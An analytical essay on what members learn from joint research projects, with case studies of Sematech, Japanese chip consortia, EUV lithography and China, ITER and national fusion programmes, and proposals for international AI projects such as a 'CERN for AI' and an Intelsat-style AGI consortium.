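The United States responded to the VLSI project in 1987 with Sematech, an Austin, Texas, consortium of 14 American chip companies. Its budget was about $200 million a year, nearly half of it from the Defense Department. About 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies for 6 to 30 months, so they could take much of the knowledge back to their employers. Only American-owned companies could join, and Sematech turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988.

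Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked how membership had changed what companies did. They considered two possibilities. Companies tend to spend too little on research that will leak to competitors, and a consortium could commit them to spending more. Or it could let them share results and stop paying for the same experiments 14 times over, in which case they would spend less. Their model of sharing comes down to

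*effective research = own research + θ × Sematech's total spending*

where *θ* is the usefulness to one company of a dollar that Sematech spends. It resembles absorptive capacity in Cohen and Levinthal's model, though it also depends on whether Sematech is working on problems the company cares about.

Irwin and Klenow used accounts from 71 American semiconductor companies between 1970 and 1993, including six of the 14 members. They compared the share of sales that members and non-members spent on research, allowing for each company's usual level, its age and the state of the industry in each year. Membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 per cent of sales. If 1.4 per cent is typical, the reduction was about $300 million a year across the industry, which supports the sharing explanation.

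The model also gives a rough estimate of how useful the joint work was. If the 14 companies are the same size, each pays 1 per cent of its sales to Sematech, and the government matches the total, Sematech spends the equivalent of 28 per cent of one company's sales. If each company's total research spending, including its contribution, then falls by 1.4 per cent of sales, its own research has fallen by 2.4 per cent of sales, and *θ* must be about 0.09. Each dollar Sematech spent would have replaced about 9 cents of research at each company, or $1.20 across all 14. That is a reasonable return on shared research, but it is unlikely to have decided which companies survived.

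Irwin and Klenow could not tell whether Sematech membership made companies more productive, because the companies' productivity varied too much from year to year. Members' profits rose relative to sales, and Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million for an investment of about $17 million a year. The American share of the world chip market recovered from 37 per cent in 1987 to 46 per cent in 1997. But the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had restrained Japanese competition, and demand was moving from memory chips to microprocessors, which American companies made well. Sematech may have contributed, but these changes would have helped American chipmakers without it.

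Sematech's early rules gave members only a limited head start over other American companies. Equipment makers that developed a product with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could use its other results for the first two years. Even these restrictions were unpopular, and Sematech soon dropped them. Micron Technology left in 1992, complaining like other departing members that too much money was going to equipment makers. It later became one of the world's three largest makers of DRAM.

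The grants to equipment makers did not save the American stepper industry. Sematech supported GCA, the company that Nikon had overtaken, but GCA's owner closed it in 1993. By the time the EUV LLC needed a manufacturer, the United States had no large stepper maker left.

### How much does a typical consortium add?

The VLSI project and the EUV LLC are famous because of what happened afterwards, so they are a poor guide to joint research in general. Sakakibara collected data on 237 consortia sponsored by the Japanese government between 1959 and 1992, in chips and many other fields. *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997), the first study to use such data on a large scale, found that a company's participation in one more project a year was associated with 4 to 8 per cent more patents for the same research spending.

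Governments prefer to invite companies that are already good at research, so in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* Branstetter and Sakakibara tried a stricter test. They counted each company's patents in the consortium's fields before, during and after the project, and compared them with those of similar companies that had stayed out. Their first estimates of the benefit were large, but the gain fell to about 5 per cent, measured by US patents, when they also allowed for lasting differences between companies in each field. Much of the members' apparent advantage had probably been there before they joined.

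The timing of the patents also suggests that members may have withheld ideas from one another. Their lead over other companies stopped growing or shrank between the fourth and eighth years of a typical project, then increased after the project ended. Many consortia owned the patents that came directly from their work, so a company with a promising idea had a good reason to keep quiet until it could patent the idea alone. The companies may also have needed a few years to build on what they had learned. Withholding ideas for this reason would be a more calculated version of what Collins found among the laser builders, who shared accurate but incomplete information.

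Consortia did better when their members worked on similar technologies and when the research was basic. They may also have done better when members sold different products, although this result was less reliable. Budget size made little difference. Tarui's laboratory fits the findings on similar technologies and basic research but not the one on different products, since its five companies competed directly in the chip market.

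A 5 per cent gain is useful, but a company could still compete without it. But the figure is an average over many ordinary projects, and a few exceptional ones may have mattered far more. Patents also miss most tacit knowledge. In 398 responses to Sakakibara's survey, research managers said the main benefits were things like training their researchers and becoming more aware of research in general. They did not consider the consortia critical to their companies' competitive position.

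### China outside the network

China was never a candidate for the EUV LLC, and under American pressure, the Dutch government has not let ASML deliver a single EUV machine to China. Chinese companies therefore can't buy the machines without having joined the consortium, as TSMC and Samsung did, so they are trying to build their own.

Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025) reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, reportedly using parts from older ASML equipment. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). Notebookcheck's *China successfully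 develops EUV machine prototype* gave 2028 or 2030 as the likely date for mass production.

China made some progress in 2026 but remained far behind. By the middle of the year it was producing its own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind before EUV, Reuters reported. It planned to make about five a year, while ASML makes about 130 of the same type, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source that was three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. ASML had reached 250 watts, the usual target for factory use, in about 2017. Later in October, Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, still described the gap as wide.

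Exclusion from the EUV network evidently won't stop China for ever, so access to it is not strictly necessary. Whether it is necessary in practice depends on how long a country can wait. If China mass-produces EUV chips in 2030, it will be about 11 years behind TSMC and Samsung. That delay would be tolerable for a country that wants a secure supply of chips for cars, phones and weapons over the next half-century, especially since Chinese factories can already make fairly advanced chips with DUV machines. It could be far too long for a country that needs the best chips now, for example to train AI systems.

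But even if the delay proves decisive, missing the consortium did not cause most of it. Japanese chipmakers can still buy ASML's machines even though Japan's Nikon was excluded from the research. China lacks both the machines and the suppliers needed to build them. If the EUV LLC had never existed and ASML had developed the technology entirely in Europe, a Dutch export ban would still have left China in much the same position.

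The United States ended up with influence over where EUV machines go, which is different from what the critics of Nikon had wanted. The American government has this influence because the machines need American parts, much as the KF-21 and KAAN need American engines. American laboratories did much of the early research, yet no American company sells the machines. Silicon Valley Group's engineers and, later, Cymer's became part of a Dutch company, so their knowledge came under foreign ownership even though many of them went on working in Connecticut and California.

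The Netherlands does not have the whole technology either. ASML could not make an EUV machine without Zeiss's mirrors or Trumpf's lasers, and the Dutch government cannot order German companies to supply them. The engineers who went to Shenzhen could take with them what they had learned at ASML, but that would not have included how Zeiss polishes its mirrors.

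## Fusion: from a shared reactor to national programmes

Years of EUV machine sales have shown that ASML won and Nikon lost, but nuclear fusion has no such result yet. Nobody has sold electricity from a fusion reactor, or even built one that generates more power than it consumes (nuclear-news, *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme*, 2026), so it is too early to say which countries joint research has equipped to win. But several members of ITER, the largest joint project in the field, are now building or planning their own fusion machines, as are some companies and countries outside it. These projects make it possible to ask what the members learned from ITER and whether outsiders can manage without it.

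### A reactor made in pieces

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, and releases energy. The nuclei repel each other, so a reactor has to heat them to more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. A *tokamak* is a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets that keep the plasma off the walls.

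According to Harding in *All In On Fusion*, Soviet scientists ran the first tokamak in 1958, but American laboratories preferred a different design and had no tokamak until 1970. The Americans changed their minds after a British team took its own laser to Moscow and confirmed the temperatures Soviet scientists had reported. Physicists at Princeton then converted their main machine into a tokamak within months. The conversion was an early sign that a strong laboratory could catch up on research it had not taken part in.

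In 1986 Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to design a large tokamak together. The present members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They signed the ITER agreement in Paris in November 2006 and are building the reactor in southern France. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives its goal as 500 megawatts of fusion power for at least 400 seconds, with 50 megawatts of heating. Physicists call the ratio between the two *Q*:

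*Q = fusion power ÷ heating power put into the plasma = 500 ÷ 50 = 10*

Even a *Q* of 10 would not make ITER a power station. It has no turbine, and it may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run. If a turbine turned a third of its fusion heat into electricity, it would generate only about 170 megawatts.

ITER's members supply about 90 per cent of their contributions *in kind*, as finished components and, in Europe's case, buildings, rather than paying into a central fund for ITER's managers to buy the parts. Europe's share is about 45.5 per cent, and each of the other six members has 9.1 per cent. Fusion for Energy, the agency that manages Europe's share, says one advantage is that contributions in kind do not depend on exchange rates. But the main purpose, according to ITER's *Manufacturing*, was to give every member industrial experience with the important technologies, so that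 it could prepare to build a demonstration reactor at home.

The members therefore divided the work on the parts that everyone wanted to learn about. European and South Korean companies make the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the plasma. American and Japanese companies make the central magnet, and four members share the work on the blanket, which lines the vessel and absorbs heat and neutrons. ITER's founders wanted every member to learn, unlike partners in fighter programmes, who divide the work in a similar way but then guard what they know.

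### The price in delay

The vacuum vessel illustrates the drawbacks of this arrangement for the members. It consists of nine sectors, each more than 14 metres high and weighing 440 tonnes. Europe was originally to make seven and South Korea two, but South Korea took over two of Europe's in 2016. Europe signed the contract for its sectors with an Italian consortium in 2010, as Bellesia records, and delivered the last in October 2026 (World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026)).

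When the early sectors arrived, the edges to be welded did not line up properly. Inspectors also found defective welds on the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which protect the very cold magnets from heat, according to Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks*. ITER's managers could not simply switch suppliers, because each member places the contracts for its own parts, and under the ITER agreement nobody can change who makes what without the consent of the members concerned.

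The members had planned to produce a first plasma in 2018, then postponed it to 2025. Under the plan ITER announced in June 2024, experiments with deuterium alone begin in 2035. The US Department of Energy expects experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel a power station would use, in about 2039.

A paper for Les Rencontres Économiques, a French economics conference, measures the delay with a schedule performance index, which is the value of the work completed divided by the value of the work planned. Before 2023 ITER's index was about 0.6, meaning the project finished only €60 million of work for every €100 million planned. Since then it has been above 1, and the paper attributes the recovery largely to better management of the interfaces between parts. ELDO had failed at this task with its rocket forty years before ITER began. By late November 2026 ITER's crews had lowered seven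 of the nine vessel modules into place, the latest with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side, and they expect to install the last two by mid-2027 (Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026)).

Supplying parts in kind does not explain the whole delay. The chair of ITER's council also blamed the pandemic and the difficulty of making parts that nobody had made before. The Livermore laboratory, which had no foreign partners to wait for, needed 20 years to build its giant fusion laser and get it fully running.

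The arrangement also makes it hard to know what ITER costs, because each member pays its own manufacturers at its own prices. In 2021 ITER put the total at about €22 billion. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors expected Europe's share alone to reach €25.8 billion (Feore 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power*). The US Department of Energy estimates that the whole project will cost $65 billion, according to Asia Times.

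### Who may use what

ITER's members wrote rules for sharing knowledge into an annex to the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), which the Official Journal of the European Union published. The annex separates *generated* intellectual property, which a member creates while working for ITER, from *background* intellectual property, which it already had or develops elsewhere. Whoever creates something owns it but has duties to the other members:

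| | Other members' public research | Other members' commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for ITER | Free and irrevocable licence | Owner must offer a licence, on terms no worse than it gives anyone else |
| Background, not confidential, and needed for ITER | Free and irrevocable licence | Owner must try to sell the part or license the knowledge |
| Background trade secrets needed for ITER | Owner must try to sell the part or license the knowledge, for payment | The same |

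These terms are generous compared with those of the F-35 or even a Japanese chip consortium. A member that withdraws also keeps its licences, which settles part of the retention problem in advance. British scientists who left Los Alamos, by contrast, lost access to their own reports.

The duties are weakest for trade secrets. A manufacturer that brings a secret welding process to ITER must let the ITER Organization use it to build and repair the reactor, but it can meet its duty to another member by selling it the welded part. The buyer then has something close to the sealed components of fighter programmes. The annex also covers know-how only if it exists "in written or otherwise documented form", which excludes a welder's judgement about when a joint is going wrong. Only members whose own factories do the welding are sure to acquire that judgement. In-kind supply therefore complements the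 property rules by giving each member tacit knowledge of the parts it makes, while the licences circulate documented knowledge among all seven.

Countries outside ITER also benefit from it, but less than members do. ITER must publish its scientific results after allowing time to patent them. All the members must agree on the rules for granting licences to companies in non-member countries, so any member can block a proposal.

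### China before and after it joined

China joined the ITER talks in 2003 and signed the agreement three years later. It had been working on fusion for about four decades by then. The Southwestern Institute of Physics in Sichuan dates from 1965, and fusion became the last stage of China's official nuclear energy strategy in the early 1980s, according to Goodrich (2025), in *Fusion and China's Quest for Energy Independence*. The country's main tokamaks are:

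| Machine | First year | Results or plans |
|---|---|---|
| HL-1 | 1984 | China's first large fusion device |
| HL-2A | 2002 | First Chinese tokamak with a divertor, which removes waste from the plasma |
| EAST | 2006 | Held a plasma at 100 million degrees for 1,066 seconds in January 2025 |
| HL-3 | 2020 | Reached 117 million degrees in 2025 |
| BEST | Completion due by the end of 2027 | Demonstration of fusion electricity planned for about 2030 |

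The first three gained nothing from ITER membership, but they relied a good deal on foreign technology. HL-2A used the vessel and magnet coils of a retired German tokamak. In Hefei, the Institute of Plasma Physics rebuilt a superconducting Soviet machine in the early 1990s before it began work on EAST. Scott Hsu, a former fusion policy coordinator at the US Department of Energy, told The Wire China that EAST was largely an American design that the Americans had never built.

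China's work for ITER began in earnest in 2008. It has taken on 18 packages of components, and the Southwestern Institute is responsible for half of them. The institute's Zhong (2026) reports in *Introduction of Fusion Research Activities at SWIP* that it delivered all the magnet supports, more than 1,600 tonnes, by November 2023. The same year, its prototype of a first-wall panel, which faces the plasma directly, passed ITER's tests. That panel had a beryllium surface, and ITER has since switched to tungsten, so the institute had to qualify a new process. It signed a contract for 57 tungsten panels in December 2025, and ITER approved the manufacturing method the following June. A method of testing parts for leaks with hot helium, developed for this work, became the first international standard in fusion research, so the institute's expertise in it is now available to anyone who buys the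 standard.

Chinese companies also won contracts to assemble the reactor. A consortium that includes the Southwestern Institute and the Hefei institute won the first in 2019. In February 2024 ITER hired China Nuclear Power Engineering to join the vessel sectors to their thermal shields and magnets before cranes lower them into the pit. Most members have learned to make their own pieces, but China has also been paid to learn system integration.

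BEST, a compact tokamak in Hefei, has reached the same stage. Workers are fitting thermal shields and magnets around the vacuum vessel, and assembly was more than half complete by October 2026, according to Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026). The state has put more than $1 billion into BEST, and another $570 million went on a nearby centre for testing reactor parts. In July 2025, state companies and other investors pledged $2.1 billion to a new company, China Fusion Energy. Harding puts China's annual public spending on fusion at about $1.5 billion, compared with $800 million in the United States.

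China's machines are not yet the best in the world. France's WEST tokamak beat EAST's record a month later by sustaining a plasma for 1,337 seconds. A stricter measure is the *triple product*, which multiplies the plasma's density by its temperature and by the time it holds its heat. HL-3 has reached 0.67 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³. A plasma needs about 3 × 10²¹, some 45 times as much, to stay hot without outside heating.

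### How much did ITER add?

Richard Pitts, an ITER physicist who has visited the BEST site, said in a story carried by Deccan Herald that China had learned a great deal from taking part in ITER and was now using that knowledge for its own advances. Duan Xuru, the chief fusion expert of the state nuclear company that owns the Southwestern Institute, said in Global Times' *International cooperation boosts China's competitiveness in controlled nuclear fusion* (2024) that ITER had greatly raised the level of Chinese research. He said the gains included trained people, manufacturing methods and experience of managing large projects.

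Both men have reasons to praise ITER, since one works there and the other's company earns money from it. But the details support what they say about manufacturing and assembly. A country that spends 18 years making parts for one tokamak very likely gets better at making parts for another.

ITER has never run, so China cannot have learned from it how to run a reactor. China learned that from its own machines and its other partners. American scientists worked on EAST and sat on BEST's board, and Hsu says American collaboration provided many of the physics tools the Chinese used to design BEST. Some observers call BEST a copy of a design by the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, though Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, says China is now innovating and "not simply copying".

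The equal shares provide a rough test of the causation premise. Six members have each contributed 9.1 per cent and received the same licences. If those had been decisive, the members' national programmes should look similar, but none of the other five governments is building anything like BEST. China's money is a better explanation. ITER's cost estimate of €22 billion puts China's share at about €2 billion over more than thirty years. The Chinese government now spends more than that on fusion in two years. On the American estimate, China's share is about $6 billion, or four years' spending. Membership may still have made that money more productive. Duan was describing absorptive capacity when he said that HL-3 would help China to "better digest and absorb" ITER's results.

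ITER seems to have given China a head start in engineering. But it was one of several foreign sources of expertise, and China's government, with 2,000 people at its oldest fusion institute alone, would probably have built large tokamaks without ITER, though a few years later and with more mistakes.

The cooperation China drew on is now shrinking. The US Department of Energy discouraged American scientists from attending the main international fusion conference when Chengdu hosted it in October 2025. Researchers told The Wire China that officials had warned them they might lose funding if they went. A month later, China announced an agreement to open its fusion facilities to scientists from ten countries, including Britain, France and Germany. If BEST works, European scientists may have first-hand knowledge of it that Americans lack.

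### India, Japan and the hosts

India has the same share of ITER as China and has taken on some of its largest parts, including the cryostat, a steel container nearly 30 metres high that encloses the whole machine. At an ITER event, Indian officials and company representatives called participation a key element of the country's research plans and the foundation of an Indian fusion industry, according to ITER's *A flurry of government plans*. Guests at ITER had reason to praise the project, but the claim is believable in India's case because its own tokamaks, a small one by 1989 and a superconducting one by 2013, could not have given its factories orders on this scale.

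India has no successor under construction so far, but it is considering a four-stage route to a pilot plant. ITER seems to have mattered more to India's industry than to China's, because India had less of its own, but India is much further from competing. Its result on the two-by-two test is still undecided, since it may yet build a reactor, but its case is already a warning to any government that expects membership to replace national funding.

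Japan's government updated its fusion strategy in June 2025, setting a more ambitious timetable and aiming to create a fusion industry. It wants to draw on what Japanese companies learned from two joint projects, ITER and JT-60SA, a large tokamak that Japan and Europe built together in Japan. Europe helped to pay for JT-60SA after Japan gave up its bid to host ITER. The strategy is good evidence that a government values what companies learn from joint projects, but weaker evidence that Japan needed them. Japan had opened a world-class tokamak of its own, JT-60, in 1985, a year before anyone agreed to design ITER, and a ministry writing a strategy will naturally build on whatever it has already paid for.

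Even ITER's hosts have begun planning to compete. In November 2026 a French minister announced a ten-year national fusion strategy while visiting the ITER site (World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026)). On 2 December the European Commission said it wanted rules, suppliers and finance in place by 2034 so that companies could build Europe's first commercial fusion plants, but it set no date for producing electricity.

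### Companies that did not wait

Private companies are the best available test of the necessity premise. Investors have put about $14 billion into them worldwide, more than half of it in the United States. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded in 2018, had raised $2.9 billion by August 2025, as much as the US government spent on ITER between 2007 and 2023. The company says that by 2027 its tokamak in Massachusetts will produce more energy than it takes to run.

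Commonwealth can attempt this with a much smaller machine because it uses stronger magnets. For a tokamak,

*fusion power per cubic metre ∝ (plasma pressure ÷ magnetic pressure)² × (magnetic field)⁴*

ITER is designed to have a magnetic field of 5.3 tesla at the centre of its plasma, and Commonwealth's machine is designed for 12.2 tesla. If the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure is the same in both, each cubic metre of Commonwealth's plasma will produce (12.2 ÷ 5.3)⁴, or about 28 times, as much power. Commonwealth's magnets use a newer kind of superconducting tape that was not available in useful amounts when ITER's members approved their final design in 2001. The members have since spent two decades learning to make the older kind of magnet. That experience is still useful, but a newcomer could skip much of it.

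Commonwealth did all this from outside ITER's working groups, in which members coordinate their tokamak experiments. Until 2025, only publicly funded researchers could belong to these groups, and company staff could attend only single meetings by invitation (Loarte, 2026, *China's ENN joins the ITPEA physics activities*). Commonwealth joined in spring 2025, seven years after its founding. The second company to join was ENN, a Chinese gas firm, in April 2026. ENN had started designing its first tokamak in 2018 and produced a plasma in it in August 2019.

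These companies are not part of ITER, but they have benefited from shared research. Commonwealth's founders trained on a tokamak that the US government paid for. To predict how well their machine would hold its heat, they used a formula that the international groups around ITER had fitted to measurements from many countries' tokamaks. Chinese physicists use the same formula to set targets for HL-3. The formula is public, so a company could benefit from the research without taking part in it, but only because others had done it. If every government had kept its measurements secret, Commonwealth's investors would have taken a much bigger risk.

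Published work seems to have helped fusion developers more than it helped the laser builders of the 1970s. Commonwealth's scientists published papers on their magnet in 2024, and in the summer of 2025 a Shanghai start-up, Energy Singularity, described a very similar one. Dennis Whyte, one of Commonwealth's founders, did not think this was mere reverse engineering, and he admired how fast Energy Singularity had found the suppliers and skills to build and test the magnet. Know-how also came through people. Jin Zhang, an engineer in London with links to EAST, told Asia Times that scientists returning from the United States were working on Energy Singularity's projects.

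ITER's managers used to assume that they would finish the reactor before passing on the knowledge, Laban Coblentz of ITER says in Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights* (2026). They have since noticed that industry is not waiting for them, and they now share the knowledge with companies during construction. This makes ITER more useful but gives its members less exclusive access to the knowledge.

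Livermore, a national weapons laboratory, is the only laboratory to have got more fusion energy out of its fuel than it put in, and it used lasers rather than a tokamak. In December 2022 its lasers delivered about 2 megajoules to a pellet of hydrogen, which released about 3, although the lasers consumed far more. Chinese weapons scientists followed the work closely in the open literature and are now building what appears to be a larger version of the laser facility in Sichuan. It is unclear how well they can run it, and Livermore's director expects they will have to learn how for themselves.

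### Britain after ITER

Britain belonged to ITER through the European Union's nuclear research programme. It left that programme with Brexit, and in 2023 the government decided not to rejoin. It is instead funding a national programme, STEP, to build a prototype power station in Nottinghamshire by about 2040. In November 2026 the agency in charge invited bids for £138 million of work. One contract is for the blanket that will breed tritium fuel, and another is for a partner to integrate the whole plant's systems.

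A country outside ITER can therefore still compete, but Britain already had long experience of joint research. From 1983 to 2023 it hosted JET, a tokamak that European countries built and ran together. In 1997 JET's plasma produced about two thirds as much power as its operators put in, a ratio that no tokamak has beaten since. When the partnership ended, Britain kept the site in Oxfordshire, where many of the staff were also based, much as Canada had kept its nuclear laboratory after the war. Britain shows that a state can reach at least the design stage without ITER if it has already had forty years of similar joint research. No country without a history of shared fusion research has come as far, but hardly any country with serious fusion laboratories lacks such a history.

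The most valuable thing ITER's members hope to learn is how a very large plasma behaves when fusion itself supplies most of the heat, a condition no tokamak has yet achieved. If BEST or Commonwealth's machine achieves it by about 2030, ITER's results will arrive too late to decide who can enter the market. If neither does, the seven members will have the only machine designed to study it, and their scientists will learn from the experiments firsthand, while Britain and other non-members will have to wait for the published papers.

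## Artificial intelligence: what joint research would and would not pass on

Companies build the most capable AI systems, and no group of governments has yet trained one together, so the field has no equivalent of ITER, the international fusion project. The best evidence on whether joint AI research leaves a country with lasting expertise comes from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, because many of the Chinese researchers it has employed since 1998 went on to lead Chinese technology companies.

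### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft (1998) promised, when it announced the laboratory, to work closely with the Chinese government and local universities and to help China develop a strong information technology industry. Wang Xuan, a professor and member of the Standing Committee of China's legislature, hoped that such foreign research would help the country train and keep talented people. The laboratory later became Microsoft Research Asia. By mid-2018 its researchers had published more than 5,000 papers, and it had around 7,000 alumni, according to Microsoft Research's *Growing a generation of computer scientists*.

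MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019) traces the laboratory's most famous result, a 2015 paper on image recognition known as ResNet. A neural network passes data through a series of layers, each of which transforms what it receives. More layers should let a network recognise more complicated patterns, but researchers had found that very deep networks made more mistakes, even on the images they had trained with. ResNet's four authors made each group of layers learn only a correction to its input:

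*output = input + correction*

An unneeded group of layers can learn a correction of nearly zero and pass its input on almost unchanged, so extra layers do little harm. The researchers who introduced this design used it to train a 152-layer network and won two of the most important image recognition contests of 2015. Between 2014 and July 2019, their paper was cited more often than any other in any academic field.

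Microsoft's researchers put the ResNet paper online as soon as they had won, and competitors quickly adopted the method. It made one addition to a kind of network that many people already knew how to build. A competent AI group could copy ResNet from the paper, without the personal contact that British laser builders had needed in the 1970s.

All four authors had studied at universities in mainland China or Hong Kong, and apparently none had worked anywhere else. By 2019 all four had left Microsoft. Kaiming He went to Facebook in California. Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang joined Megvii, a Chinese computer vision company that the US government later put on a trade blacklist for its part in surveillance in Xinjiang. Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, a self-driving car company in Beijing.

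Other alumni had become the chief technology officer of Alibaba and the president of Baidu. Jiang Daxin spent more than 16 years at the laboratory before he co-founded the model developer StepFun in 2023, according to The Wire China's *China's AI Industry*. Kai-Fu Lee, the laboratory's first head, now runs another developer, 01.AI. A Microsoft manager has called this network of alumni one of the company's greatest contributions to Chinese research. Baining Guo, a senior scientist at the laboratory, repeated a claim that more than half of China's technology leaders had worked there, but he was celebrating its twentieth anniversary and gave no count to support it.

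Microsoft's Beijing laboratory is strong evidence for the transfer and retention premises. People who left it could join a fast-growing company nearby, whereas Yugoslavia had few good jobs to offer the scientists it had sent abroad.

It is harder to say how much of their success they owed to the laboratory. MacroPolo considers it clear that China's AI industry would have developed significantly later without the laboratory. That is plausible for the early years, when Chinese graduates had few other places to do research of this quality. But the laboratory stood next to Tsinghua University and could choose among the best students in the country, many of whom would have done well anywhere. Nobody has compared them with equally good graduates who went elsewhere, in the way that Giorcelli and Li compared steel plants with and without Soviet teachers.

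Alternatives also multiplied. Baidu opened an institute for deep learning in 2013, and if Washington had forced Microsoft to close its laboratory the year before, the researchers who developed ResNet might have gone to Baidu instead. Universities trained some of the most important people in AI today. A single university laboratory produced the circle of Tang Jie and his former student Yang Zhilin, according to Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China’s Surprising AI Leap* (2026). Tang helped found the model developer Zhipu, and Yang founded its competitor Moonshot AI. Yang also took a doctorate in the United States, so his training was not purely Chinese, but neither company needed a joint research programme.

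### Why a company taught more than a treaty would have

No government negotiated what Microsoft's researchers in Beijing could learn. The company wanted good recruits and better products, and it got both. The researchers' work improved Windows and the Xbox and produced a better way of typing Chinese. In return, Microsoft put up with losing people to competitors. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would have had to settle who owned the results and what each side could see, and officials on both sides would have worried about the other gaining more.

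Engineers have learned almost nothing from cooperation on AI between the American and Chinese governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) records that AI was first on the agenda of a summit between the two presidents in 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss AI, and that November the presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, American and Chinese academics were working together more than academics from any other two countries.

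Microsoft became more careful as the rivalry grew. It kept researchers in China off the small teams with early access to OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024). It also restricted their work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media, and refused to hire students from universities with links to the Chinese military. Colleagues at the laboratory's outpost in Vancouver could use OpenAI's systems freely. Microsoft had begun moving some of its best Beijing researchers there in 2023, according to TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023). A year later it offered to relocate 700 to 800 staff in China, most of them working on machine learning, according to the South China Morning Post (2024), although the company mentioned only "a small number of employees".

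In August 2026, AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window* described Microsoft as still scaling back there. Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* still lists laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, so the withdrawal is less complete than the Soviet one of 1960. It has a similar weakness, however. Microsoft can limit what its current staff learn about new models, but thousands of former staff have already taken their experience elsewhere.

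### A CERN for AI

Several researchers have proposed that governments build advanced AI together. Two of the most detailed plans, neither of which has been carried out yet, are named after earlier joint projects. Members would learn very different things from the two projects.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution modelled partly on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its founders would be European states and a few trusted partners, such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. One reason the paper gives for joining is that scientists and engineers would bring techniques back to their home institutions.

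Security would limit how much joint research passed on. Universities and companies across Europe would share the less sensitive work, in programmes lasting five to seven years. Research with military uses, such as AI for cyberattacks, would nearly always go to in-house teams at a secure central site, with very little outside collaboration. The institution would probably also train its largest models in-house, because a team that stays together learns more about such work. Full members would have access to the sensitive research, but partial members would not.

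The know-how for training the most advanced models would therefore build up in one place. A country with no staff on the secure teams would learn little of it, even if it were a full member. The host country would gain most, because many of the staff would settle nearby and some would stay if the project ended, as staff on earlier projects did in Canada after the war and in Oxfordshire after JET.

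Petropoulos and colleagues also suggest three ways of releasing models. The institution would publish the less dangerous ones for anyone to use and modify. It would license riskier ones to approved companies, which would receive the *weights*, the numbers a model learns during training and needs to run. The most dangerous would stay on the institution's own computers, and customers could only send them questions. A member's companies would therefore have the least opportunity to study the most powerful models, which a competitor would most want to understand.

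### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project led by the United States to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project's structure is based on that of Intelsat, the American-dominated satellite consortium. The author calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but the details are specific enough to show what members would learn.

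There would be nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four make essential parts of the chip supply chain. Members would invest in proportion to their shares, which would also determine their votes:

| Shareholder | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The other eight founders together | 15 |
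| Countries that agree not to train frontier models | 10 |
| Other governments, companies and individuals | 23 |

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the models or whether to release their weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If every share carried a vote, the founders together would have 67 per cent, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else. Companies could buy shares but would not vote. The eight smaller founders would average less than 2 per cent each, but any four of them could block a major decision.

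They would have much less influence over who learned to build the models. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop them, and Forethought suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The companies' engineers would choose the training data, run the experiments and find out why some failed. Most member governments would gain access to the results but little of the know-how.

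The other founders would get some protection against the United States taking over the project. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and all the founders' leaders would have access to switches to shut the data centres down. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, which nobody could unlock without the consent of two thirds of the founders. These measures would let a government stop the project, but its engineers would learn nothing from a piece of an encrypted file. They would learn more from running a data centre, though that takes different skills from training a model.

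A founding member could ask for places for its researchers at the contractor, much as Britain got its scientists into Los Alamos. Forethought expects the United States to want talented people from other member countries, so some might be welcome. But members would have to ban frontier training outside the project, so researchers who returned home could not practise what they had learned. After a few years a country might have many former project staff but no working team. American industry was in a similar position when it lost the ability to make Fogbank.

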